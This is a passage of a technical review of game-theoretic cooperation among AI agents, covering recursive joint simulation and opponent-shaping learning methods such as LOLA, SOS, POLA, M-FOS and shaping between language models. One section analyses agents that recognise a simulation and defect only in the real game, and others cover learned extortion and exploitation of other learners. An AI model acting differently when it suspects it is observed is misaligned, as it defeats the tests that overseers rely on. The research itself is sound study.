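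If the payoffs contain no coincidental ties and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, finding every equilibrium takes time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table. This is much faster than any known method for games in general, because each player uses at most two actions in every equilibrium of such a game.

The advantage can disappear when there are ties. For any game, Kovařík and colleagues can build a simulation game of similar size that is just as hard to solve. It is also co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one, so no known method can do this quickly in all cases.

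### Recursive joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes a hypothetical device that simulates both agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and lets them watch the result together before they act. If the simulated agents have no such device, the real agents still defect, because they know from having watched a simulation that they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do next.

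The recursive version gives the simulated agents the same device. With probability *p*, the device simulates the whole situation, including any further simulations, and shows the agents everything that happened in it. With probability 1 − *p*, it runs no simulation and the agents must act immediately. This second possibility keeps the chain of simulations finite, as ε does in εGroundedFairBot. The agents care only about payoffs in the real game.

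An agent can now count the simulations below it, but it can't tell whether it is being simulated itself. Suppose both agents use grim trigger, meaning they defect if they have seen any defection, and the device refuses 1% of the time. An agent that has seen only cooperation then has a 1% chance of being real and a 99% chance of being simulated. If it defects and is real, it earns 5. If it defects and is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and the real game ends in mutual defection, which pays 1. Defecting therefore earns 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

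This calculation depends on the agent's belief about where it is, and philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a person wakes up without knowing whether she has woken before, and there are rival rules for what she should believe. Most of these rules give the same answer for the simulation device, because by the time an agent has to act, it knows how many simulations are below it, and only one pair of agents in any run sees that number. The probability that *n* levels lie above it is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*), however many lie below.

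The game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which players value each round at *p* times the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Only the last round determines the payoffs, but the players never know which round is last, so they weight each one by its chance of being the last. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, with any number of players. Punishers can coordinate because everyone sees the same simulation, whereas the pirates had private simulations and could not. Cooper and colleagues describe their shared random list as roughly a way to get the same effect without a central device.

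The theorem allows unfair outcomes here too. One agent could demand that, whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, the other cooperate while it defects, and threaten to defect forever if the other refuses. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect principals to use such a device only if they all agree to it, and so only when they expect an equilibrium that is better for everyone than playing without it. That would rule out the worst outcomes, but agents could still extort an unequal share of the gains.

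### Agents that recognise a simulation

All these results require agents to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. In a program game this is automatic, because a simulated program receives the same kind of input as a real one and no other information. A deployed AI agent might be able to tell that it is being simulated by using a clock, its memory or an internet connection.

A program that recognises enough of εGroundedFairBot's simulations can profit from defecting. Suppose it recognises a fraction *a* of them and always cooperates in those. In the simulations it does not recognise, and in the real game, it defects with probability *d*. εGroundedFairBot then defects with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *a*)*d*, so (1 − ε)(1 − *a*) replaces *k* in the earlier payoff formula. Defection is unprofitable only if this product is at least 2/3. At ε = 0.1, a program that recognises more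 than about 26% of simulations can profit from occasional defection, and one that recognises more than about 44% can profit from defecting whenever it does not recognise a simulation. A program that recognises every simulation can earn 5 by always defecting in the real game.

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that it may become hard to keep agents from telling a simulation from the real game as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. They add that a player might share fake source code, or change the code after sharing it, so that the simulated agent is not the one that plays.

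*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* distinguishes two objections to the idea that a simulation could be indistinguishable from reality. One is that this is impossible in principle, for instance because a simulation can't be conscious and an agent can tell whether it is conscious. The other is that, in practice, a sufficiently capable agent might always find some randomly chosen experiment that exposes the simulation. The agents in these models are software, so running a faithful copy is possible in principle, and the practical objection is the more serious one. A simulator has to reproduce everything the agent can observe, which gets harder the more of the world the agent can check.

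## Learners that anticipate how another agent will learn

The programs in the last three sections stay fixed once their principals submit them. But a learning agent's policy changes after every batch of games, so reading or simulating it shows only how the agent plays now. To predict how it will play later, another agent must also know its learning rule. An agent that knows this rule can choose its own behaviour so that the other agent learns a policy that benefits the first. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when both agents could gain.

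### The LOLA update

The first method built for this purpose was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues. The two agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected payoffs *V*₁ and *V*₂, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. ∇₁ denotes the gradient with respect to θ₁, the direction of change that raises a function fastest, and ∇₂ denotes the gradient with respect to θ₂. A naive learner moves θ₁ a small distance along ∇₁*V*₁.

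A LOLA learner assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂, where η is the step size. It tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the step is small, this payoff is roughly *V*₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂*V*₁. Both factors in the product depend on θ₁, so differentiating gives three terms:

∇₁*V*₁ + η(∇₁∇₂*V*₁)∇₂*V*₂ + η(∇₁∇₂*V*₂)∇₂*V*₁

- ∇₁*V*₁ is the naive gradient.
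- η(∇₁∇₂*V*₁)∇₂*V*₂ corrects the naive gradient for where agent 2 is about to move. Hutter labels it "anticipate".
- η(∇₁∇₂*V*₂)∇₂*V*₁ measures how agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's step, and how much agent 1 would gain from the change. Hutter labels it "shape".

Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipating term to concentrate on shaping, and later work restored it.

A simplified game shows what the terms do. Agent 2 moves first in a Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates with probability *y*. Agent 1 sees the move and cooperates with probability *q* if agent 2 cooperated and *r* if it defected. As in the first section, agent 2 earns an average of 3*q* by cooperating and 1 + 4*r* by defecting. Agent 1 earns an average of 5 − 2*q* when agent 2 cooperates and 1 − *r* when it defects. If *y*, *q* and *r* are all 0.5 and η is 0.2, agent 1's gradients are as follows.

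| Agent 1's parameter | Naive | Anticipating | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, cooperation with a cooperator | −1.0 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| *r*, cooperation with a defector | −0.5 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −3.6 |

A naive learner lowers both *q* and *r*, because defecting always gives it a higher payoff once agent 2 has moved. Agent 2 then has no reason to cooperate. The shaping term raises *q* and lowers *r* because both changes make cooperation more attractive to agent 2 and agent 1 gains 3.5 for each unit increase in *y*.

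Shaping works here only because agent 1's policy responds to what agent 2 does. In the ordinary one-shot game, agent 1's policy is only a probability *p* of cooperating, and agent 2 gains 1 + *p* by defecting. Cooperating more would make agent 2 learn faster to defect, so the shaping term also favours defection. Foerster and colleagues therefore used repeated games, while Hutter later applied LOLA to one-shot games between agents that predict each other's moves.

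### Tit-for-tat from learning

Their main test was an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent remembers only the last round. A policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of −1 per round, and mutual defection gives each −2. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3.

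Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the LOLA play as tit-for-tat, and 21% of the naive play. The measure must be loose, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had really cooperated through tit-for-tat, their average would have been about −1.8. When the learners had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

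The next table shows what principals would earn by choosing each learning rule, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Naive learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A principal earns more with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule the other principal picks, and both principals do best when both pick LOLA. So the choice between these two rules is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, although the base game is. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order learner, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than LOLA earns against itself, so principals had no reason to add further levels of anticipation. The researchers tested only gradient-based rivals, however, and warned that other search methods might find ways to exploit LOLA.

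"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests LOLA learners in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both take every coin they can, each has an expected score of 0. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour. That figure fell to about 60% when the LOLA learners had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour. They could not recover the true parameters, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

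### Two shapers on a tandem

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which two LOLA learners harm each other. Two agents sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces *x* and *y*, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their payoffs are −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*x* and −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*y*. Each wants the forces to cancel out but would rather be the one who pedals forwards.

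Each agent's naive gradient is 2 − 2(*x* + *y*), so naive learners stop when *x* + *y* = 1, where their payoffs add up to 0. A LOLA learner goes past this point because it predicts that if it pedals harder, the other agent will learn to ease off, which would raise its own payoff. Both learners do this, so both pedal harder and neither eases off as much as the other predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at *x* + *y* = 4/3, where their payoffs average −4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

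Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the anticipating term and multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. The number shrinks when shaping would turn the update against the direction set by the other two terms, and also near any point where the naive gradients vanish. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate, SOS converges to a stable resting point if it starts near one, a guarantee that LOLA lacks.

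In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS pairs averaged 0. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA pairs. LookAhead, which anticipates the other agent's learning but doesn't try to shape it, mostly defected in that game. The shaping term that hurts learners in the tandem game therefore also produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

SOS gives up some bargaining power for stability. Hutter shows this with an ultimatum game in which a proposer either splits $10 evenly or offers $2 and keeps $8. The responder can reject the unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with a large enough η may learn to refuse, because refusals teach the proposer to be fair. An SOS responder never learns to refuse, because its update can't point the opposite way from LookAhead's.

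Hutter also paired LOLA and SOS learners on the tandem in 100 runs, and LOLA exploited SOS. Under their update rules, the SOS learner reduces its force whenever *x* + *y* is above 1, while the LOLA learner increases its own until the sum reaches about 1.3. The sum settles between these two values, but the LOLA learner keeps pedalling harder and the SOS learner keeps reducing its force, so payoff shifts from SOS to LOLA for as long as they train.

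The principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses. Hutter expects competing principals to choose LOLA unless they can coordinate. In principle, the earlier remedy would work if each principal could submit a learner that uses SOS only after confirming that the other learner does too. This would require access to the other agent's learning code before training starts.

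### When the other learner is not naive

When two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. Many researchers thought this mistake caused LOLA's problems in the tandem game. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *COLA* by removing the mistaken assumption.

One possible fix is to add levels, so that each learner assumes the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this too, and so on, but these predictions may never converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, each extra level roughly doubles the predicted step. COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the infinite chain by training two neural networks, one per agent, to output parameter updates. Training adjusts them until each agent's update is the right shaping step given the other's actual update.

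COLA's learners predict each other correctly, but they still push too hard in the tandem game. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can move agents away from stable resting points, so LOLA's false assumption about the other learner was not the cause. With large step sizes, COLA converged in games where LOLA did not, and it was the only method they tested that reliably reached the fair split in the ultimatum game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, COLA learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat with a large step size, but with a small one, it and every other method they tried ended in defection.

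### The same behaviour with different weights

LOLA has another weakness that matters more for neural networks. It measures steps in terms of parameters, so two networks with different weights get different updates even if they behave identically. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory. The researchers rewrote the five numbers behind each policy in a new coordinate system that could still express every policy. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat in the original coordinates but never in the new ones. It also often failed when a neural network replaced the five numbers.

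POLA, a method from Zhao and colleagues, limits how far an agent's behaviour can move in one update, regardless of how much its weights change. It assumes that the other agent's update has the same kind of limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the ideal version, agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it. The ideal version usually takes too much computation, so in practice POLA approximates it with many small gradient steps.

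When the agents' networks could use the whole history of play, pairs of POLA agents cooperated almost all the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while pairs of LOLA agents often learned to defect. The POLA agents' cooperation was conditional, since they defected against an opponent that always defected.

POLA also lets an agent learn without seeing the other agent's network weights, because only behaviour matters and any model that reproduces the other agent's choices will do. POLA agents that fitted such a model to observed moves did about as well in the Prisoner's Dilemma as those that read the weights, and slightly worse in the Coin Game. The agents that fitted a model still had to know the other agent's payoffs, assume a learning rule for it and simulate many games for each update.

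### Learning to shape over many episodes

LOLA and the methods that correct its flaws look only a step or so ahead, and they need formulas for how the other agent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which learns from experience instead of using such formulas. It treats the whole course of the other agent's learning as one long game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next episode of the base game, and the reward is what that policy earns in the episode. Between episodes, the other agent updates its policy using its own learning rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a strategy for choosing policies that earns a high total reward over, for example, 100 of the other agent's updates.

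M-FOS does not require the other agent's learning rule, but in simple repeated games it takes both agents' current policies as input. In the Coin Game, where the policies are too large for this, it uses records of past play.

What M-FOS learns depends on its training partners. Trained against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it discovered extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter rewards the other agent for cooperating but keeps most of the gains for itself. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA, as Foerster and colleagues had thought some other method might. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) contrasts this exploitation with the reciprocity that M-FOS learns when trained against other M-FOS agents. Lu and colleagues had to introduce such partners gradually, starting with naive learners, because learning between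 two M-FOS agents is otherwise unstable.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified M-FOS into a single recurrent network, one that carries a memory from one moment to the next. This network, called Shaper, keeps its memory when an episode ends, so it can both respond to recent moves and track how the other agent's play changes between updates. It needs only its own observations. The other agent may be learning from many parallel games at once, which a shaper in one game can't see, so Khan and colleagues also tried pooling Shaper's memory across those games, but Shaper usually didn't need this.

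Khan and colleagues tested Shaper on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Melting Pot in which cooperating takes a sequence of movements. Shaper scored 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5. M-FOS scored 15.5 and its partner 23.9, while agents that did not shape scored at most 7. In the Coin Game, Shaper exploited its partner, gaining 4.6 while the partner lost 3.4. The highest score in that game, 5.4, went to an older method with no memory beyond the last step. Khan and colleagues conclude that simple strategies are enough to shape learners in the Coin Game, which makes it a poor test of long-term shaping. Coin Game results are therefore also weaker evidence for LOLA and POLA.

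### Cheaper updates and an investment game

Another line of work keeps a formula for shaping but reduces the computation enough for large networks. LOQA, which Milad Aghajohari and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that the other agent tends to take the actions it values most. An agent can then influence the other's choices by changing how much the other values those actions, without calculating how the other's parameters will change. LOQA works only when agents choose from a fixed list of actions.

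Advantage Alignment, from 2025, removes that limit. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average result in the same situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula. For two agents, agent 1 replaces its own advantage *A*₁ at time *t* with

*A*₁(*t*) + βγ · *G*₁(*t*) · *A*₂(*t*)

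where *G*₁(*t*) is the discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. If things have gone better than usual for agent 1, *G*₁ is positive and it favours actions that are good for agent 2. If they have gone worse, it favours actions that are bad for agent 2. The rule resembles tit-for-tat, except that agent 1 responds to its own results and not directly to the other's moves. It can be added to standard learning algorithms and works with more than two agents. Agent 1 does need an estimate of *A*₂, and therefore some knowledge of what agent 2 is rewarded for.

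Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors act over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and climate disasters cause losses for all of them. Advantage Alignment agents spent less on mitigation and ended with more total wealth than agents trained by a standard method, even when the investors in the standard group were rewarded for backing climate-conscious companies.

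The result is better evidence about the algorithm than about climate policy. With the simulation's original settings, self-interested agents already did about as well as any group could, so there was no dilemma to solve. Duque and colleagues created one by making each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) is the first study of shaping between language models. LOLA uses second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for such large networks, and Shaper depends on a recurrent memory that these models lack. The paper's method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory in the prompt. The shaper reads the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, such as three mutual defections and one mutual cooperation. The count continues across episodes,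 so it gives some information about how the other model has changed.

Both agents were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Each chose its action with a single token, without writing out any reasoning. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive model updated its weights after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial, to maximise its total reward. The shaper could therefore learn which behaviour earned more reward after the naive model had adapted.

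When two naive models trained together on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned to defect and earned 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it steered the remaining naive model into play that the shaper could exploit. Shapers also exploited naive models in Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve, and in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Garcia Segura and colleagues then tested games where the shaper had more to gain from helping its partner. Shaping improved coordination and raised the pair's total payoff in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the stag, and in a more cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

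The shaper never saw the other model's weights, learning rule or payoffs. However, the other model retrained on every 20 rounds of play, and the shaper had hundreds of rounds of training to discover how it reacted. A shaper could not influence a deployed model through retraining if that model's weights stayed fixed during the interaction, although the model might still adapt to what it reads in its prompt. The study also used a model far weaker than current ones, so it shows that language models can learn to shape another model's behavior, but not how well a stronger model would shape others or resist being shaped.

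### Shaping with less access

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) further reduces what a shaper has to read. It proves that the shaper's gradient splits into a direct term and a shaping term whenever the other agent updates an internal state by a smooth rule. In LOLA that state is the other agent's parameters. The new method uses the other agent's beliefs instead, which involve far fewer numbers and change by a known formula. The shaper must then know how the other agent revises its beliefs, but not how it trains its network.

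*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) goes further with DUOS, whose learning rule was itself learned rather than designed by hand. A separate network learned the rule by trial and error over many simulated lifetimes of 100 matches each. After each match, the finished rule adjusts the agent's policy using the agent's own payoff table and the moves it has seen. Lee and colleagues place *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) in a related group with Shaper. Agents in that group also act on their own history, but their learning happens inside the network that plays.

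The table compares what the methods need.

| Method | Information about the other agent during play | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS | Parameters and payoffs | Assumes a naive learning rule and a step size |
| COLA | Parameters and payoffs | Assumes the other agent uses the matching update |
| POLA | Policy, or a model fitted to its moves, and payoffs | Assumes a learning rule; needs a simulator of the game |
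| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Estimates of what each action is worth to it | Needs its rewards to make those estimates |
| M-FOS | Policy in simple games; past play and rewards in the Coin Game | Practice against agents that are learning |
| Shaper, ShapeLLM, DUOS | Observed moves only | Practice against agents that are learning |

The methods at the bottom of the table still need access, but at an earlier stage. Someone must supply learning agents for the shaper to practise on, and these must resemble the agents it will meet. During training, DUOS also used exact payoffs, which Lee and colleagues calculated from both agents' policies.

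Lee and colleagues compared DUOS with earlier methods in tournaments on five games. With scores scaled from 0 (the worst in a game) to 1 (the best), DUOS averaged 0.82, Shaper 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and naive learners 0.39. M-FOS could read its opponents' policies in four of the five games but finished behind DUOS and Shaper, which could not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Reciprocator read its opponent's policy and payoffs and played 2,048 practice matches before each update, yet it scored only 0.16. These methods differ in many ways, so the tournaments do not isolate the value of access, but the results show no sign that more access was an advantage. Lee and colleagues left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce those methods' published results.

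DUOS did not learn to shape in the Coin Game, where its rule was almost the same as an ordinary policy gradient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the evidence for shaping is strong. After 50 matches against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in 14% of rounds. The naive learner had therefore learned to cooperate in the original matches because of how DUOS kept changing its policy, not because of the policy DUOS ended with.

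When DUOS played a copy of itself, both agents cooperated 99.8% of the time by the final rounds. Copies from separate training runs also cooperated. Self-play had made up 40% of DUOS's initial training, whereas the tournament versions of Shaper and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners. They did much worse against their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, Shaper and M-FOS had learned to drive straight on because naive learners swerve. DUOS did not swerve for them either, and most of their games against it ended in a crash.

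## Gradient learners that predict each other's move

LOLA learners cooperated in repeated games, where a policy can respond to the other agent's last move. One-shot games have no last move, so Hutter let each agent predict how the other will play against it and base its own action on that prediction. This setup combines the approaches in the last two sections, since the agents must learn by gradient steps policies that resemble εGroundedFairBot, the program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result.

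### A policy with four probabilities

In a game with two actions, four probabilities define a policy.

| Symbol | Probability that the agent | Value for εGroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | predicts the other agent before acting | 1 − ε |
| *g* | cooperates when it acts without predicting | 1 |
| *q* | cooperates after predicting cooperation | 1 |
| *r* | cooperates after predicting defection | 0 |

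Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the agents' overall probabilities of cooperating. Agent 1 either acts without predicting or responds to a predicted move, so

*p*₁ = (1 − *s*₁)*g*₁ + *s*₁[*q*₁*p*₂ + *r*₁(1 − *p*₂)]

This has the form *p*₁ = *m*₁ + ρ₁*p*₂. Here *m*₁ = (1 − *s*₁)*g*₁ + *s*₁*r*₁ is how often agent 1 cooperates with a certain defector, and ρ₁ = *s*₁(*q*₁ − *r*₁) measures how strongly it responds to the other agent's cooperation. Agent 2 has a matching equation, and solving the pair gives

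*p*₁ = (*m*₁ + ρ₁*m*₂) / (1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

Hutter derives the general version, with matrices in place of these numbers, by adding up every possible chain of predictions. If both agents always predicted and always copied, ρ₁ and ρ₂ would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. This corresponds to the infinite regress of two CopyBots. Hutter therefore caps *s* at 0.999, so each agent acts without predicting in at least one game in a thousand.

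During training, the agents compute expected payoffs from the formula instead of running simulations, and they take a gradient step after every one-shot game. Even a naive learner's gradient therefore includes its policy's effect on the other agent's action through prediction, an effect that ordinary policy-gradient methods leave out. A naive learner ignores only the other agent's future learning.

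### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hutter's payoffs are 30 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, and 40 and 0 when one agent exploits the other. Agent 1's expected payoff is therefore 10 − 10*p*₁ + 30*p*₂. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 10 and raises the other agent's by 30.

Agent 2 answers each unit of extra cooperation from agent 1 with ρ₂ units of its own, so agent 1's payoff changes with *p*₁ at a rate of 30ρ₂ − 10. A naive learner therefore moves towards cooperation if ρ₂ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below. Hutter started all four probabilities close to 0.5, which made *q* and *r* nearly equal and ρ nearly zero. Pairs of naive learners always ended in mutual defection.

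An opponent-aware learner has a further reason to change, because it can influence its opponent's next step. The direction of agent 2's step depends on the sign of 30ρ₁ − 10, and agent 1 controls ρ₁. By raising *q*₁ and lowering *r*₁, agent 1 can turn that step towards cooperation, and each unit of cooperation is worth 30 to agent 1. This incentive is the same shaping term as before, here in a one-shot game.

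Each learner's look-ahead depends on η, the learning rate it assumes for the other. Hutter kept the real learning rate at 1 and tried seven values of η from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs of 1,000 steps for each. When η was far below the real rate, LOLA learners behaved like naive ones and defected. Mutual cooperation was almost certain when η was about three times the real rate. At much larger values, other outcomes became more common again, but mutual cooperation was still the most likely. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged 29.8 in the final game at η = 3 and 23.9 at η = 30. SOS learners, which limit the shaping term to keep learning stable, behaved in much the same way.

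Hutter also checked whether principals would have a reason to keep raising η to outwit each other, and found that in this game they would not. When a LOLA learner with η = 3 met one with η = 1, the two averaged 29.4 and 29.6. A value near 3 was close to the best choice against every rival Hutter tried, so two principals choosing among these learners would end up with cooperation by default.

The learned policies differed from εGroundedFairBot and from each other. At η = 1, both learners in a pair had *q* close to 1, but one often defected when it acted without predicting. Its partner often acted without predicting and often cooperated even when it predicted defection. The first learner earned slightly more, 29.2 against 28.7. Payoffs kept fluctuating after 200 steps, which Hutter takes as a sign that the learners were still trying to take advantage of each other.

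### Why naive learners abandon a cooperative start

Naive learners might fail only because they never come across a conditional policy. To test this, Hutter started some pairs near εGroundedFairBot, with *s*, *g* and *q* at about 95% and *r* at about 5%. Cooperation between naive learners was high at first but began to decline after a few hundred steps. LOLA pairs with the same start kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps.

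The formula explains the decline. At the starting values, ρ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, well above the 1/3 at which cooperation becomes worthwhile. Each naive learner therefore tries to cooperate more. It can raise *r* and forgive predicted defections, which also prevents one defection from setting off a chain of others. It can also lower *s* and predict less often, because at the start an agent cooperates about 64% of the time after predicting and 95% of the time otherwise.

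Both changes reduce ρ, because an agent that forgives more or looks less responds less to what the other agent does. A naive learner ignores this drawback, since it computes its gradient with the other agent's parameters held fixed. But if ρ falls below 1/3, the other agent gains by defecting and starts learning to defect. In Hutter's runs, *s* fell first and *q* followed.

LOLA learners are under the same pressure towards unconditional cooperation, and they too ended up more forgiving than εGroundedFairBot. Their shaping term counters this pressure because it accounts for how one learner becoming less responsive would lead the other to learn to defect. They settled on an *r* high enough to stop most chains of retaliation and low enough to keep defection unattractive.

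### What transparency did and did not achieve

Writers on AI risk often say that transparency itself makes cooperation possible, which is correct as a description of which equilibria exist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for instance, lists mutual transparency among the ways to build trust between agents and reach more efficient outcomes, while noting that it has no practical applications yet. In Hutter's paper, however, being able to predict each other was not enough to make learners cooperate. The naive learners had the same policies and the same ability to predict, and they defected.

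Cooperation needed both opponent-aware learning and the ability to predict the other player's move. LOLA learners without that ability would have no way to reward cooperation, so they would defect, as in the ordinary one-shot game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* correctly summarises the result as a failure of best-response learning and a success for LOLA and SOS.

The success is also modest. Hutter fixed the form of the policies in advance, so the learners only had to find good values for four numbers, and they knew each other's parameters, payoffs and gradients exactly.

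### The game of chicken

Hutter's second game is chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Swerving counts as cooperation and going straight as defection. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma except that both drivers get −30 if neither swerves, so the best reply to a driver who goes straight is now to swerve. The game has two equilibria without randomisation. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

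Pairs of naive learners always found one of these equilibria, in which one learner always went straight and the other always swerved, for an average payoff of 20. Small initial differences determined which one swerved, but opponent-aware learners could control this. In one example, an SOS learner with η = 3 learned to stop predicting its opponent and always go straight, a move game theorists compare to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Its opponent, with η = 1, could then do no better than swerve.

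The next table gives the row learner's average payoff in the final game when both learners use LOLA.

| | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **η = 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **η = 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **η = 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A learner with η = 3 exploits opponents that look less far ahead and those that look further. Those that look further do badly because they overestimate how far the opponent will keep moving in its current direction. If both principals choose η = 3, they average about 21, hardly better than two naive learners. Mutual swerving became the most common result for LOLA pairs at some intermediate values of η, but the outcomes for SOS pairs never differed significantly from those of naive learners.

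These figures come from the exact version of LOLA, which recalculates the payoffs at the opponent's predicted parameters. The original papers used the first-order approximation, which extends the current slopes in a straight line. With the approximation and a large η, both LOLA and SOS learners could end up going straight into each other, the worst outcome for both. When neither is swerving, the naive gradient pushes each of them to swerve more. But each also predicts that the other is about to swerve, and going straight against a driver who swerves gives a payoff of 40. If η is large enough, the effect of this prediction outweighs the naive gradient, and both keep going straight.

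Letcher and colleagues had designed SOS to prevent this kind of arrogance, but their safeguard restrains only the shaping term, and in chicken the anticipating term causes the problem.

Hutter also ran both experiments as repeated games in which the agents had a memory of one round. The Prisoner's Dilemma results were similar, with cooperation most likely when η was between about 1 and 10. In chicken, mutual swerving was more common in the repeated game than in the one-shot game with prediction, over a wide range of η. Prediction is therefore a good substitute for repetition when the problem is trust, but less so when the agents have to settle who gives way.

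### Parameters in place of programs

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, describe a setting where simple gradient learners learn to cooperate. Each player chooses a vector of parameters θᵢ instead of a program. A fixed rule, called the semantics, turns both players' vectors into a probability for each action in the base game. The game is closed-source if each player's action depends only on its own vector, and open-source otherwise.

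As in program games, an equilibrium is a set of vectors from which no player gains by changing its own. Todorov and colleagues prove two existence results, though neither shows that the equilibrium is cooperative. Both assume that each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set of vectors and that the semantics is continuous, so small changes in the vectors make only small changes in behaviour. An equilibrium then always exists if players may randomise over their vectors. One without randomisation exists if, in addition, for any fixed opponent and any payoff level, the vectors that give a player at least that payoff form a convex set. This condition rules out payoffs with several separate peaks.

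In their main example each player has one parameter between −5 and 5, and player 1 cooperates with probability

*p*₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Player 2's rule is the same with the parameters exchanged. The coupling γ sets how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter, and γ = 0 is the closed-source game. Since each player reads a parameter and not an action, no chain of predictions arises and the model needs no cap.

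### The coupling threshold

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, player 1's expected payoff is

*U*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ + 4*p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂

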